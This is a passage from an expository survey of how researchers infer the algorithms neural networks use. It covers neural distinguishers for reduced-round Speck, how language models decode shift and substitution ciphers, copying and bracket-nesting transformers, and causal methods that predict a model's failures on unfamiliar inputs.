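Suppose the tester XORs both halves of the final ciphertext with a word $a$. The left half $l'$ becomes $l' \oplus a$, as it would if the last round key were $k \oplus a$ instead of $k$. Speck XORs $l'$ into the right half, so that key change would also XOR the right half with $a$. The masked ciphertext is therefore exactly what Speck would produce if only its last round key were different.

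Five round keys contain 80 bits, but all come from one 64-bit key, so they can't be independent. A network that exploited this connection might detect a last key that doesn't fit the others. Gohr's networks could not distinguish these masked pairs from real ones, as Bao, Lu and colleagues (2023) recount in *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis*. This counts against the key-schedule candidate, but not conclusively, because a network could still exploit a connection among the earlier round keys.

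The two masks together also narrow down which ciphertext values the network uses. The table shows their effect on the 4-bit example, with each string split into two halves of two bits:

| Mask | Pair | Difference | XOR of each string's two halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1010, 0110 | 1100 | 00, 11 |
| 0011 | 1001, 0101 | 1100 | 11, 00 |
| 0101 (01 twice) | 1111, 0011 | 1100 | 00, 11 |

The mask that repeats one word preserves the XOR of the two halves, which an unrestricted mask usually changes. In Speck, the equations above give $l' \oplus r' = r \lll 2$, so anyone with the ciphertext can calculate the right half from before the last round without knowing the key. The last round adds this value, denoted $y$, to the rotated left half.

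### Random numbers with a chosen difference

Benamira and colleagues built a different kind of out-of-specification input for the trained five-round network. They collected real pairs that the network had scored above 0.9 out of 1 and sorted their ciphertext differences by frequency. For each difference, they generated 10,000 random 32-bit numbers and XORed each with the difference to make its partner. These pairs have a typical difference, but their values are otherwise random.

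A rule that uses only the difference must give all 10,000 pairs the same answer, and the difference table accepts them all. The network accepted about 75% of the pairs for most of the 1,000 most frequent differences.

Bao and colleagues concluded from this figure that the network was probably checking a condition on two bits. Two random bits have four equally likely combinations, so a rule that rejects one combination accepts 75% of pairs. The researchers began looking for such a condition in the way Speck adds numbers.

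Of the 25 most common ciphertext differences, 23 had acceptance rates between 74% and 76%, and the other two had rates of 37% and 38%. A ciphertext difference determines the difference between the two values of $y$. The first 23 all give the same difference in $y$, and the other two share a different one. The network's behaviour therefore seems to depend on the state of the cipher before the last round.

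Benamira and colleagues found more direct evidence of this. They used the correct keys to decrypt the high-scoring pairs by one or two rounds and listed the resulting differences. They then made new pairs with those differences and encrypted them up to round five with random keys. The network accepted 99% or 100% of the pairs for almost all of the 1,000 most common differences.

They also identified a pattern of 12 bits in the difference after three rounds. About 88% of real pairs have this pattern, and the five-round network accepted 99.3% of those pairs. Its overall acceptance rate implies that it accepted only about a quarter of the real pairs without the pattern. The network never receives the round-three difference, so it must be responding to traces of it in the ciphertexts.

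### How a carry gives a pair away

The last round of Speck adds two 16-bit numbers, $x$ and $y$, to get $z$, and then XORs $z$ with the last round key. For each pair of ciphertexts, we can calculate both values of $y$. We can also calculate the difference between the two values of $z$, because the key cancels out. The values of $x$ remain hidden, but in real pairs some bits of their difference are predictable.

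Take the commonest difference on Benamira and colleagues' list and consider only the last three bits of each number. The two values of $y$ agree there, and the two values of $z$ differ only in the twos place. In real pairs, the two values of $x$ usually differ only in the twos place as well. Whether this combination is possible depends on how $y$ ends:

| Last two bits of $y$ | Can the sums differ only in the twos place? |
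|---|---|
| 00 | Always |
| 01 | Only if $x$ is even |
| 10 | Never |
| 11 | Only if $x$ is odd |

For example, if $y$ ends in 010 and the two values of $x$ end in 000 and 010, the sums end in 010 and 100. Only the second addition carries a 1 into the fours place, so the sums differ in two places. A pair with this $y$ can't have the expected difference in $x$, so it is unlikely to be real.

A quarter of random numbers give a $y$ that ends in 10. A method that rejected exactly the pairs with such a $y$ would accept 75% of the random pairs with this difference, which matches the network's behaviour.

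This check is one case of the rules that Bao and colleagues derived. Other rules work further along the number, where the differences at one position can reveal what carries into the next. All of them combine a prediction about the difference in $x$ with a known bit or two of $y$. To add the rules to the classical method, the researchers look up the probability $p$ of the pair's difference in the table and apply each relevant rule:

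$$p \leftarrow (1 + (-1)^s)\,p$$

Here $s$ is 0 if $y$ satisfies the rule and 1 otherwise. Satisfying a rule doubles the probability, because half of the possible values would have failed, and violating one reduces the probability to zero.

### How much the rules explain

Bao and colleagues measured the table's accuracy with and without the rules. They also wrote a slower program that considers every possible difference in $x$ instead of predicting one. It weights each possibility using $y$ and the difference table for one fewer round.

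| Rounds | Difference table | Table with rules | Network | Full calculation using $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.07% | 92.15% | 92.73% | 93.62% |
| 6 | 75.84% | 76.63% | 78.76% | 79.49% |
| 7 | 59.13% | 59.62% | 61.55% | 62.37% |
| 8 | 51.16% | 51.17% | 51.35% | 51.87% |

The rules close about 65% of the gap between the table and the network at five rounds, but only 27% at six and 20% at seven. One reason is that the difference in $x$ becomes harder to predict with more rounds. The check on the last two bits of $y$ depends on a bit that is 0 in about 94% of real pairs at five rounds, 80% at six and 48% at seven.

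The full calculation beats the network at every number of rounds, so the ciphertext differences and $y$ contain enough information to account for the network's accuracy. That doesn't show that the network performs the same calculation. The calculation needs a table of more than 30 gigabytes, which the network is too small to store, so the network must at least use a much more compact approximation.

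Bao and colleagues also applied the rules to the network's scores. If the network had not already been using this information, the rules should have made it more accurate, as they did for the table. Instead, its accuracy stayed the same at four rounds and fell slightly at five to seven. The researchers conclude that the network probably already uses these rules or something equivalent. This is reasonable evidence, but it doesn't show how the network uses them.

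Accuracy is a coarse way to compare two methods, since they can make equally many mistakes on different pairs. Benamira and colleagues compared individual decisions. They built a method without a neural network that decrypts one round with every possible value of the relevant last-round key bits and averages the probabilities from a difference table. It agreed with the five-round network on 97.6% of 100,000 pairs, and with the six-round network on 95.0% of pairs. If the two methods made their mistakes independently, they would agree on only about 87% of pairs at five rounds and 67% at six.

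That is strong evidence that the two methods use much the same information. But these were ordinary real and random pairs, and the methods might disagree more often on masked pairs or on random numbers with a chosen difference.

### Testing a fixed network and training a new one

Gohr's masking test and the 75% test both used networks that were already trained. Researchers have also trained new networks on restricted inputs. This measures how much information this kind of network can learn to use from those inputs, but it doesn't show what the original network does with that information.

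Bao and colleagues trained separate six-round networks to distinguish random pairs from real pairs with various masks:

| Mask on the real pairs | Information that survives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Everything | 79.06% |
| One random word on all four halves | The ciphertext difference and $y$ | 79.11% |
| One word on both left halves, another on both right halves | The ciphertext difference | 75.58% |
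| XOR of all four halves, with nothing else shown | The difference in $y$ | 67.21% |

A new network given only the difference is about as accurate as the classical table, which scores 75.84%. Adding $y$ restores the accuracy to that of a network given unmasked pairs. Benamira and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained networks on the ciphertext difference alone. Their networks scored 90.6% at five rounds, 75.4% at six and 58.3% at seven, slightly below the table each time.

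The third row uses the same kind of mask as Gohr's main test, so we can compare a fixed network with a new one. Gohr's six-round results imply that the fixed network would score about 68% at distinguishing masked real pairs from random pairs. A new network scores nearly 76% on that task. The fixed network was trained with ciphertext values that the mask destroys, while the new network was trained without them. The 68% score alone would lead us to underestimate how much information the difference carries, and the 76% score alone would not show whether the original network used anything else.

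Training a new network can also show that a pattern is learnable without showing that an existing network has learned it. Benamira and colleagues trained a network to detect their 12-bit pattern from ciphertexts two rounds later, and it was 96.6% accurate, so a network with this architecture can recognise the pattern. The evidence that Gohr's network responds to the pattern comes from the earlier test, which kept that network fixed.

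For the key schedule, though, training a new network is the more demanding test, because Gohr's networks had learned to distinguish real pairs from random ones and might not have learned to use a feature that helped little with that task. Bao and colleagues trained a network specifically to distinguish real pairs from real pairs masked with one repeated word, and it failed too.

A related experiment shows that the one-word mask can reveal when a network uses information about the key. Bao and colleagues encrypted the two plaintexts in each real pair under two keys with a chosen difference. For one choice of key difference, networks scored 77.5% on unmasked pairs and 75.4% on masked ones. The researchers traced the extra accuracy to the key schedule, where the chosen difference forces a relationship between particular bits. The failures with a single key are more convincing because the same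 mask changed the accuracy here.

### Simon and a small version of AES

The NSA published Speck together with another cipher, Simon, and networks trained on the two seem at first to have learned different things. Gohr, Leander and Neumann (2022), in *An Assessment of Differential-Neural Distinguishers*, showed that for a class of ciphers these networks can use only features based on differences. According to Bao and colleagues, this result covers Simon with 32-bit blocks. But they also report that a Simon network can come close to the accuracy of the difference table for one fewer round, which it could not do using the ciphertext difference alone.

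The two findings are consistent if the network uses the difference before the last round. In Simon, the ciphertext reveals every value that enters the last round's nonlinear step. Anyone can therefore undo that step for both ciphertexts and calculate the exact difference one round earlier, because the round key cancels out. In Speck, the ciphertext reveals $y$ but not $x$, so the earlier difference is partly uncertain.

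Bao and colleagues tested this explanation by removing Speck's final XOR with the round key, which reveals $z$ as well as $y$. A network trained on this version came close to the accuracy of the table for one fewer round, as Simon networks do.

The masking test rules out a network that uses only the difference between the ciphertexts, but not one that first works back to an earlier difference. A random mask would destroy the values that a Simon network needs to calculate that earlier difference, so the network could distinguish real pairs from masked ones even if it ultimately used only differences.

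For another cipher, the evidence suggests that the network uses only the ciphertext difference. Benamira and colleagues trained a network on three rounds of a miniature, 16-bit-block version of AES, a widely used block cipher. They then gave it 100 random pairs for every possible difference. The scores for each difference clustered around one value, so the ciphertext values had little effect. The network's accuracy was 61.0%, slightly below the 62.3% of a difference table built from the same amount of data. The same method produced the 75% result on Speck, so it can evidently support either conclusion.

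### Later work on what the networks use

In *Local Constraints Behind Fourier Analysis of Neural Distinguishers for SPECK32/64*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached the carry rules by a different method. They started with a trained network and measured which *parities* (XORs of chosen sets of input bits) its output follows. They showed that the most important parities can be rewritten in terms of the last addition. Some of these depend only on differences, while others also depend on ciphertext values. Specific conditions on carries explain why each is useful.

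Hwang and colleagues also applied the idea of the masking test to the training data for a related task. They matched the two classes of ciphertext pairs so that the ciphertext difference could not distinguish them, which forced the network to use the ciphertext values. Its most important parities again corresponded to conditions on individual bits of an arithmetic operation, this time the borrows in a subtraction.

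Networks that receive only differences learn features that cryptographers can already describe. In *On the Mismatch between Neural-Discovered Differential-Linear Features and Long-Round Distinguisher Construction*, Peyrin, Wang and colleagues (2026) extracted parities of the ciphertext difference from such networks. For another function, SipHash, they compared the extracted parities with an exhaustive search of parities that involve only a few bits. The extracted parities were concentrated among the strongest.

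The features a network learns to use can still depend on the exact task. On a version of Speck with 128-bit blocks, networks trained on 8 rounds relied on parities that were much stronger over those rounds than the one cryptographers had chosen for an 18-round analysis. When Peyrin and colleagues extended the networks' parities to 18 rounds, they were considerably weaker than the cryptographers' parity. With extra pressure to use few bits, the cryptographers' parity appeared among the candidates in the first layer in 9 of 30 training runs, but the networks' final decisions still relied more on the others.

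Gohr's networks also left some information unused. In *Rethinking Learning-based Symmetric Cryptanalysis*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) processed the ciphertexts before giving them to a network, which made the patterns easier to learn. They report the first gain in accuracy since 2019 for networks on this version of Speck, and they extended the method from eight rounds to nine.

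## Shift and substitution ciphers in language models

Gohr's networks classify encrypted messages without decrypting them. Language models can decode some simple text ciphers, and their mistakes give clues to how they do it.

A *shift cipher* moves every letter a fixed number of places forward in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. To decode FDW, we move each letter back three places, which gives CAT.

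At least four candidate algorithms could produce some correct answers:

| Candidate algorithm | Predicted accuracy | Predicted errors |
|---|---|---|
| Shift every letter correctly | The same for every shift and every word | None |
| Recall shifts that are common in training text | A peak at 13 | Failures on rare shifts |
| Guess likely text | Highest for familiar words and sentences | A familiar word in place of an unfamiliar one |
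| Shift one place at a time, with slips | Falls with distance | Wrong letters, however familiar the word |

A shift of 13 is especially useful for telling these apart. It is by far the most common shift online, because people on forums use it to hide spoilers and puzzle answers. It is also the longest distance, since moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. If each one-place move succeeds with probability $r$, a seven-letter word with shift $n$ comes out right with probability

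$$r^{\,7\min(n,\,26-n)}$$

With $r = 0.99$, the step-by-step candidate predicts 93% accuracy for a shift of 1 or 25 but only 40% for 13, its lowest value. The recall candidate predicts a peak at 13. Shifts of 1 and 3 are less useful for telling the two candidates apart because they are both common and short.

### Likely sentences and common shifts

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to decode shift-ciphered sentences without showing their working. They took 100 sentences from a news site, then made a less likely version of each by replacing some words, and a very unlikely version by shuffling the result. At a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of the original sentences and 13% of the shuffled ones. An algorithm that shifted each letter correctly would decode both equally well.

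On the original sentences, GPT-4 scored 82% at a shift of 1, 2% at 2 and 76% at 3. It scored at least 50% at 13 and below 3% at all other shifts. The size of the shift can't explain why it did so much worse at 2 than at 3, but Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and it is common in tutorials.

The researchers also changed one word in each news sentence to a similar but implausible one. In one sentence, names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed". Both models restored the likely sentence more often than they gave the correct one. This is stronger evidence of guessing than low accuracy alone, because a guessing algorithm would produce that particular wrong word.

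At rare shifts, GPT-4 sometimes produced famous quotations. It decoded a sentence beginning "As a doctor of humanities" as "To be or not to be", even though a shift cipher doesn't change the length of words and the second word had only one letter. Other errors came from the wording of the task, as when GPT-4 decoded "This decision" as "This decryption" at a shift of 2.

The published version, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, explains these errors with Bayes' rule:

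$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{input}) \propto P(\text{input} \mid \text{output})\,P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the ciphertext, and the second measures how likely the answer is as text. For a perfect decoder, only one answer fits, so the second factor doesn't matter. Suppose a model treats "chanted" as fitting 10 times better than "changed", but "changed" is 100 times more likely in that sentence. The model will then favour "changed" by 10 to 1. If the model can hardly decode the shift, every answer fits about equally well, so it will favour famous text. The formula describes the pattern of errors, and the researchers don't claim that a model calculates the two factors separately.

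This version tested five models, and all but Gemini 1.0 had a peak at 13. Claude 3 also did well on some rare shifts, so recall of common shifts can't be its only method.

### Decoding one letter at a time

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) asked GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 405B to decode single words, writing out each decoded letter before the answer. Every word had seven letters and was two tokens long for GPT-4, so differences in tokenisation did not affect that model's results. The researchers sorted the words into five groups by probability, from words like "shrines" to strings like "xcbrouw", and encoded them with all 25 shifts.

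GPT-4 scored zero on most shifts when it did not write out its steps, and averaged 32% when it did. It was almost perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters, so the arithmetic was not the problem.

GPT-4's accuracy with written steps had features of three of the candidates. It was higher for probable words and peaked at a shift of 13. Apart from that peak, it fell as the shift grew to 12 and recovered towards 25. In a statistical model of GPT-4's successes, the probability of the word, the frequency of the shift and the shift distance in the shorter direction all had clear effects.

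The wrong letters also suggest that GPT-4 shifted letters both backward and forward. With a shift of 22, Y should become C, which is 22 places back or 4 forward. A model that confuses the two methods might go 4 places back and write U. For shifts of 20 to 23, the distribution of GPT-4's letters had a second peak at this error.

The researchers compared the written letters with the final answers, using 100 words in each row:

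| Shift | Words | All written letters right | Final answer right | Final answer right after a wrong letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Most probable | 26 | 53 | 34 |
| 4 | Least probable | 21 | 8 | 1 |
| 13 | Most probable | 16 | 70 | 55 |
| 13 | Least probable | 16 | 26 | 19 |

At a shift of 13, GPT-4 got all the letters right equally often for probable and improbable words, but its final answer was right 70% of the time for probable words and 26% for improbable ones. Most of the effect of probability therefore seems to arise when the model turns the letters into a word. This step can also turn correct letters into a wrong answer, as it did for 14 of the 21 correct letter sequences for the least probable words at a shift of 4.

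GPT-4 wrote every letter correctly less often at a shift of 13 than at a shift of 4, but gave the correct answer more often. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that at 13 it can also go directly from the encoded word to a memorised answer. The table doesn't show how many letters were wrong in each word, so the errors at 13 may instead have been smaller and easier to repair.

However, GPT-4 did need to write out the letters. When the researchers told it to work out each letter but write an asterisk instead, its accuracy fell to about as low as when it answered without steps.

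Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combines memorisation, a preference for probable text and an error-prone form of reasoning. The evidence that all three factors matter is strong. Whether GPT-4 moves one place at a time is less clear, because any method that is less reliable for distant letters would produce a similar curve.

### Nonsense words as a control

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, gave GPT-4o both English words and random nonsense words. Its decoding accuracy, when it was free to show its working, was:

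| Text | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

GPT-4o's advantage at a shift of 3 disappeared with nonsense words. The researchers think it may have memorised how particular English words look at that shift. A general skill at shifting letters by three places would have helped with both kinds of text. But the test used only 25 texts of each kind, and nonsense words may also be harder because they split into unfamiliar tokens.

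GPT-4o could almost always write a correct table matching each cipher letter to its plain letter. But even when asked to write the table before decoding the text, it still usually got the text wrong at shifts of 6 and 9.

### Do reasoning models still show these patterns?

Reasoning models get extra training on solving problems and write out long working before they answer. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on OpenAI's o1-preview. Its accuracy on shift ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable.

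Common shifts had a smaller advantage than before. On probable sentences, o1-preview did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12, but on less probable ones it did better with 13. It also used far more tokens on shifts of 12, even where its accuracy was almost the same. A tester who looked only at accuracy on probable sentences would have missed these differences.

Later reasoning models come close to a perfect score on part of Prabhakar and colleagues' test. In *Strategy-Induct*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) report that o3-mini scored 93.6% to 98.4% across all 25 shifts, depending on how much reasoning it did, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o. Scores this high leave little room for a peak in accuracy at a shift of 13. However, Chen and colleagues tested only the most probable group of words, so their results can't show whether o3-mini is still more accurate when the text is likely.

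In the same study, o3-mini's accuracy at the highest reasoning setting fell to 24.6% when the prompt told it to choose a strategy first. The drop came from answers in the wrong format, so it isn't evidence of how the model decodes.

Some reasoning models from 2025 showed a bias toward likely text in their chains of thought. Musawi and Lu found that QwQ-32B often expressed doubt about its decoded nonsense words because they weren't English, and ran out of tokens before answering. DeepSeek-R1 expressed similar doubts about the one nonsense text they gave it, but decoded it correctly.

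DeepSeek-R1 failed all five times it was asked to encode "rakibo zlmqwe" with a shift of 3. The right answer is "udnler coptzh". Four of the five answers had the right letters but with two adjacent ones swapped, as in "udnelr coptzh". None of the four candidates predicts this error, which suggests that the model shifted the letters correctly and then put them together in the wrong order.

A model that can solve shift ciphers also can't necessarily solve other ciphers. In *CipherBank* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 solved 73% of the shift-cipher problems but only 0.4% of those using a *Vigenère cipher*, in which a repeating keyword sets a different shift for each letter. Over nine ciphers, R1 averaged 26% and o1 averaged 41%.

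The old patterns clearly remained in o1-preview, though the effect of common shifts was weaker. The preference for likely text remains untested in o3-mini. Testing for it in a current model would require long, improbable messages at rare shifts, so that the model makes enough errors to show a pattern.

Another test uses an input with no right answer. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) gave three small models random strings and asked which shift had produced them. All the shifts were equally plausible, but each model had its own preferences. Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured one low shift, a preference the researchers suggest may reflect Caesar's cipher. These preferences show what a model guesses without evidence, but not how it decodes text when given the shift.

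### Substituting whole words

A *substitution cipher* replaces each symbol with another according to a fixed key, which need not follow the order of the alphabet. *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) substitutes tokens, and the models have to work out what they can from examples in the prompt. One task is to classify product reviews as positive or negative after a cipher has replaced some of the words. In the reversible version, "love" might always become "today", while in the irreversible version each occurrence becomes a different random word.

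With 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B classified 72.3% of Amazon reviews correctly under the reversible cipher and 64.7% under the irreversible one. With 50 examples, accuracy was 82.6% and 72.5%. Across four models and four tasks, accuracy was higher under the reversible cipher in 13 of 16 comparisons, usually by a few percentage points.

The irreversible cipher is a good control because it replaces the same words and differs only in replacing them inconsistently. The gap therefore shows that the models learned something from consistent replacement, but they may not have learned which word each replacement stands for. A model could notice that "today" tends to appear in positive reviews without inferring that it stands for "love". Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can improve in this way without fully solving the cipher.

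A tester could separate the two explanations by choosing examples in which "today" appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. The word by itself would then carry no information about the label, but the model could still infer from context that it means "love". A more direct test is to ask the model to write out the original review.

Language models can fail badly when asked directly to decipher text. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to undo an unknown letter substitution in an unnamed language. When the language was Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, the model consistently guessed English. The paper concludes that any success on its enciphered texts comes from learning the enciphered language without deciphering it. That is plausible, although a model might use parts of a key that it can't state when asked.

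### Learning a key from pairs of letters

Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues trained a 9.5-million-parameter transformer to decode letter substitutions (*Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?*, 2025). Each prompt used a new random key and alternated cipher letters with their plain letters. The network had to predict the next plain letter. There are about $2^{88}$ possible keys, so the network could not have memorised them.

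A simple procedure is to look up each cipher letter among the earlier pairs. If the letter hasn't appeared yet, it is best to guess from the statistics of English. On English text, the network was slightly more accurate than a program that used the lookup and guessed the most common unused letter when the lookup failed.

The researchers then replaced the English text with random letters to test whether the network relied on lookup or on language statistics. Its accuracy stayed close to that of the comparison programs, although it needed more examples to match its accuracy on English. This is good evidence that the network uses the pairs.

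Even a perfect lookup program would learn more slowly from random text than from English, because the next letter is less likely to have appeared already. After 20 random letters, that probability is $1 - (25/26)^{20}$, or about 54%. In English, where a few letters are very common, it is about two-thirds. The need for more examples therefore doesn't imply that the network depended on English. Reporting accuracy separately for letters that had and hadn't appeared would remove this effect.

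Korrapati and colleagues also trained transformers on Vigenère ciphers with a keyword of fixed length. Testing these networks on random letters would rule out help from English, but would not be enough to identify the procedure. Suppose the keyword has three letters, and the first pair shows E becoming C, a shift of two places back. A network that works out the shift can decode a G three letters later as E, even if G has never appeared at that keyword position, but a network that only looks up earlier pairs can't. After one pair for each letter of the keyword, the first network should make no further errors on any text, while the second would need examples of up to 26 different letters at each position.

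### When language statistics are part of the algorithm

Random letters are no use for testing a solver that receives only the ciphertext, such as the transformer ALICE (2025). Every key decrypts the ciphertext to another string of random letters, so the solver cannot identify the correct key. A solver needs language statistics to succeed at this task, so using them is not a shortcut.

A tester can still check whether such a solver finds one key and applies it throughout. The tester could encrypt a long passage of ordinary English that contains "chanted" where "changed" would be more natural. The two words differ by one letter, and the rest of the passage shows which cipher letters stand for T and G. A solver that applies the key will write "chanted", while one that chooses each word by how well it fits the sentence will write "changed".

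## Checking the inferred algorithm against the model's internals

A tester can combine separating inputs with evidence from inside a network in either order. If a network rejects "))((", for example, the tester can look inside it for parts that track nesting. Or the tester can first work out from the internals which algorithm the network seems to use on ordinary inputs, then predict its answer to an unusual one. A correct prediction is good evidence for the explanation, because the tester didn't use that answer to form it.

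### Two ways of copying letters

A small experiment on copying letters began with the networks' internals. The experimenter trained two attention-only transformers on sequences of 24 letters. Each sequence was a random block of six letters written four times, so a network could predict everything after the first block by copying. One network had two layers, and the other had a single layer with *smeared keys*, which mix each position's key vector with the previous one and let one layer do copying that normally takes two. Their test losses were similar, at 1.24 for the one-layer network and 1.40 for the two-layer network.

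Their attention patterns suggested different copying rules. The one-layer network mostly copied from the latest block, and the two-layer network from the earliest place where the next letter had appeared. Both rules give the same letters when all the blocks are the same. To separate them, the experimenter began sequences with two different blocks, as in XYZRSTABCDEF, and measured each network's loss on two possible continuations:

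| Continuation | One-layer network | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| XYZRSTXYZRST (copies the earliest block) | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| ABCDEFABCDEF (copies the latest block) | 0.73 | 6.42 |

A lower loss means the network gave those letters a higher probability. Each network favoured the continuation that its attention patterns had suggested, but the difference was much larger for the two-layer network. Its losses correspond to typical per-letter probabilities of 48% for the first continuation and 0.16% for the second. The one-layer network's were 37% and 48%, so it favoured the latest block only slightly.

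A failure on valid but rare inputs could also be predicted from the weights. Both networks had learned to lower the probability of writing the same letter twice in a row. That usually helps, because a random letter matches the one before it only 1 time in 26, but it is wrong for blocks like AABBCC. On sequences of such blocks, both networks' losses rose to 2.31.

### Attention heads that track nesting

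Li and colleagues similarly predicted that, among their 270 bracket networks, those that follow the nested rule would show signs of nesting in their attention, even on ordinary strings, where the equal-count rule gives the same answers.

A *violation* is a position where the running tally $t(j)$ is below zero. Let $a(j)$ be the attention that a head pays to position $j$ from the end marker, where the network gives its classification. The head tracks violations on a string if some cutoff $\theta > 0$ satisfies one of these conditions at every position:

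$$a(j) \ge \theta \text{ exactly when } t(j) < 0, \qquad \text{or} \qquad a(j) \ge \theta \text{ exactly when } t(j) \ge 0$$

The ordinary string "())(((" has the tally 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, so only its third bracket is a violation. A head that gives this bracket 40% of its attention and each of the others 10% tracks violations, as does one that gives it 2% and each of the others 15%. Li and colleagues counted a head as violation-tracking if its attention distinguished violations from other positions in this way on at least 80% of the strings that contained both.

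None of the one-layer networks had a head that tracked violations on ordinary strings, and none came close to the nested rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the withheld strings. The absence of such a head was weaker evidence against the nested rule, because 32% of the networks that rejected more than half of the withheld strings did not have one.

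The researchers also tested how well this evidence predicts the rule of networks they hadn't used to fit the predictor. Each score below is the probability that a predictor ranks a network that is close to the nested rule above one that isn't, so 0.5 is chance. For the last column, they fitted the predictor without any networks that had the tested network's combination of depth and weight decay.

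| Evidence | Familiar combination | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| Has a violation-tracking head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, number of heads and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing how the researchers had built a network predicted its rule better than internal evidence did for familiar combinations, but only the internal evidence helped for new ones. General statistics that aren't specific to nesting, such as the size of the largest attention weight, predicted the rule slightly better than the violation-tracking heads did. The heads' success is therefore weak evidence that these networks apply the rule by tracking violations, since the tracking could be just one of several visible signs of the rule.

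The evidence from English questions is weaker. Li and colleagues looked for heads that attend to the main auxiliary just before the network starts writing the question. Of the 79 networks, 59 had such a head, and about 76% of these favoured the main-auxiliary rule on the separating questions. The reported figures imply that about 40% of the other 20 did too.

### Flattening the attention

To test whether the bracket networks needed these attention patterns, the researchers flattened the attention in every head, so that each position attended equally to itself and all earlier positions. If a network applies the nested rule by tracking violations, flattening should make it accept more of the withheld strings.

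The result depended on the type of head:

- A *violation-detecting* head always pays more attention to violations. Flattening attention in networks with these heads made them accept more withheld strings, as expected.
- A *sign-matching* head attends to violations if the final tally is negative, and to the other positions if it isn't. Flattening attention in networks with these heads made them reject more withheld strings, which brought them closer to the nested rule.

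Both types were about equally associated with the nested rule, so a pattern that helps predict the rule can also work against it. Flattening one head at a time and replacing each head's attention with its average pattern both had weaker effects in the same directions.

One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that a sign-matching head directs attention away from the violations that justify rejecting a string, because all the withheld strings end with a tally of zero. Flattening the attention would return some of it to the violations. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads either malfunction on unusual strings or develop as a side effect of learning the nested rule.

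The reversal also depends on how the researchers classified the heads. They predicted the rule from behaviour on ordinary strings, but sorted the heads for this comparison by behaviour on the withheld strings. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on ordinary strings switched to favouring violations on the withheld ones. When the researchers instead classified heads by their behaviour on ordinary strings, flattening tended to weaken the nested rule for both types. The reversal therefore applies to heads that a tester could identify only by using the withheld strings.

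Flattening reduced accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and unusual strings had a correlation of 0.24. The low correlation is not very surprising, since accuracy on ordinary strings hardly changed. But the result means that an ablation that seems harmless on ordinary inputs may greatly change the answers to unusual ones. Li and colleagues suggest that networks have backup mechanisms that work on ordinary strings but become unreliable on others.

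### Can an explanation predict behaviour without being causal?

Li and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an explanation partly by whether it predicts the model's answers to unseen inputs, even if the internal pattern used to make the prediction doesn't cause those answers. They compare this to genetics, where studies can link red hair to painkiller tolerance without showing that one causes the other.

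In their question-forming networks, ablating the heads that attend to the main auxiliary changed the average score on separating questions by less than one percentage point, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed perfect. The heads were associated with the rule, but the networks didn't need them to follow it. The researchers describe the reversal in the bracket networks as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

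This approach needs many comparable networks whose answers to unusual inputs are known. That is practical for small bracket networks, but a tester with only one large model can't check whether a pattern usually accompanies a particular rule. The association may also not hold in networks with a different design.

### Causal evidence and unfamiliar inputs

Causal tests can be more useful for predicting when a single model will fail. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The candidate algorithm compares the price with each limit and answers yes only if the price passes both comparisons.

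Their most successful method, *counterfactual simulation*, works as follows:

1. Use activation patching on ordinary questions to find the internal values that represent a step of the algorithm.
2. Run the model on a new question and record those values.
3. Copy them into runs on several ordinary questions that the model answered correctly.
4. Check how often the resulting answers match the algorithm's predictions.

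If the copied values often give the wrong result, the model probably didn't carry out that step properly on the new question, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues compared this with the model's own confidence and with classifiers trained to predict correctness from internal values. They tested the methods on ordinary prices in dollars and then on prices with a lira sign, which lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. The scores give the probability that a method ranks a correct answer above a wrong one:

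| Method | Dollar prices | Lira prices |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Classifier using the last token of the prompt | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Classifier using the causal values | 0.955 | 0.693 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The classifiers were best on ordinary prices but much worse on unfamiliar ones. Using the causal values helped the classifier only a little, so most of the advantage on this task came from testing what those values do, not just from knowing where they are.

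Counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of 10 unfamiliar settings, and its average score was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. It works best when researchers already know the algorithm, as they do for simple symbolic tasks. On ordinary multiple-choice questions from many subjects, where researchers know little about the mechanism, it did slightly worse than using the model's confidence.

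Some values in early layers strongly affected the model's output but were poor predictors of mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these values easily whether or not its final answer is right.

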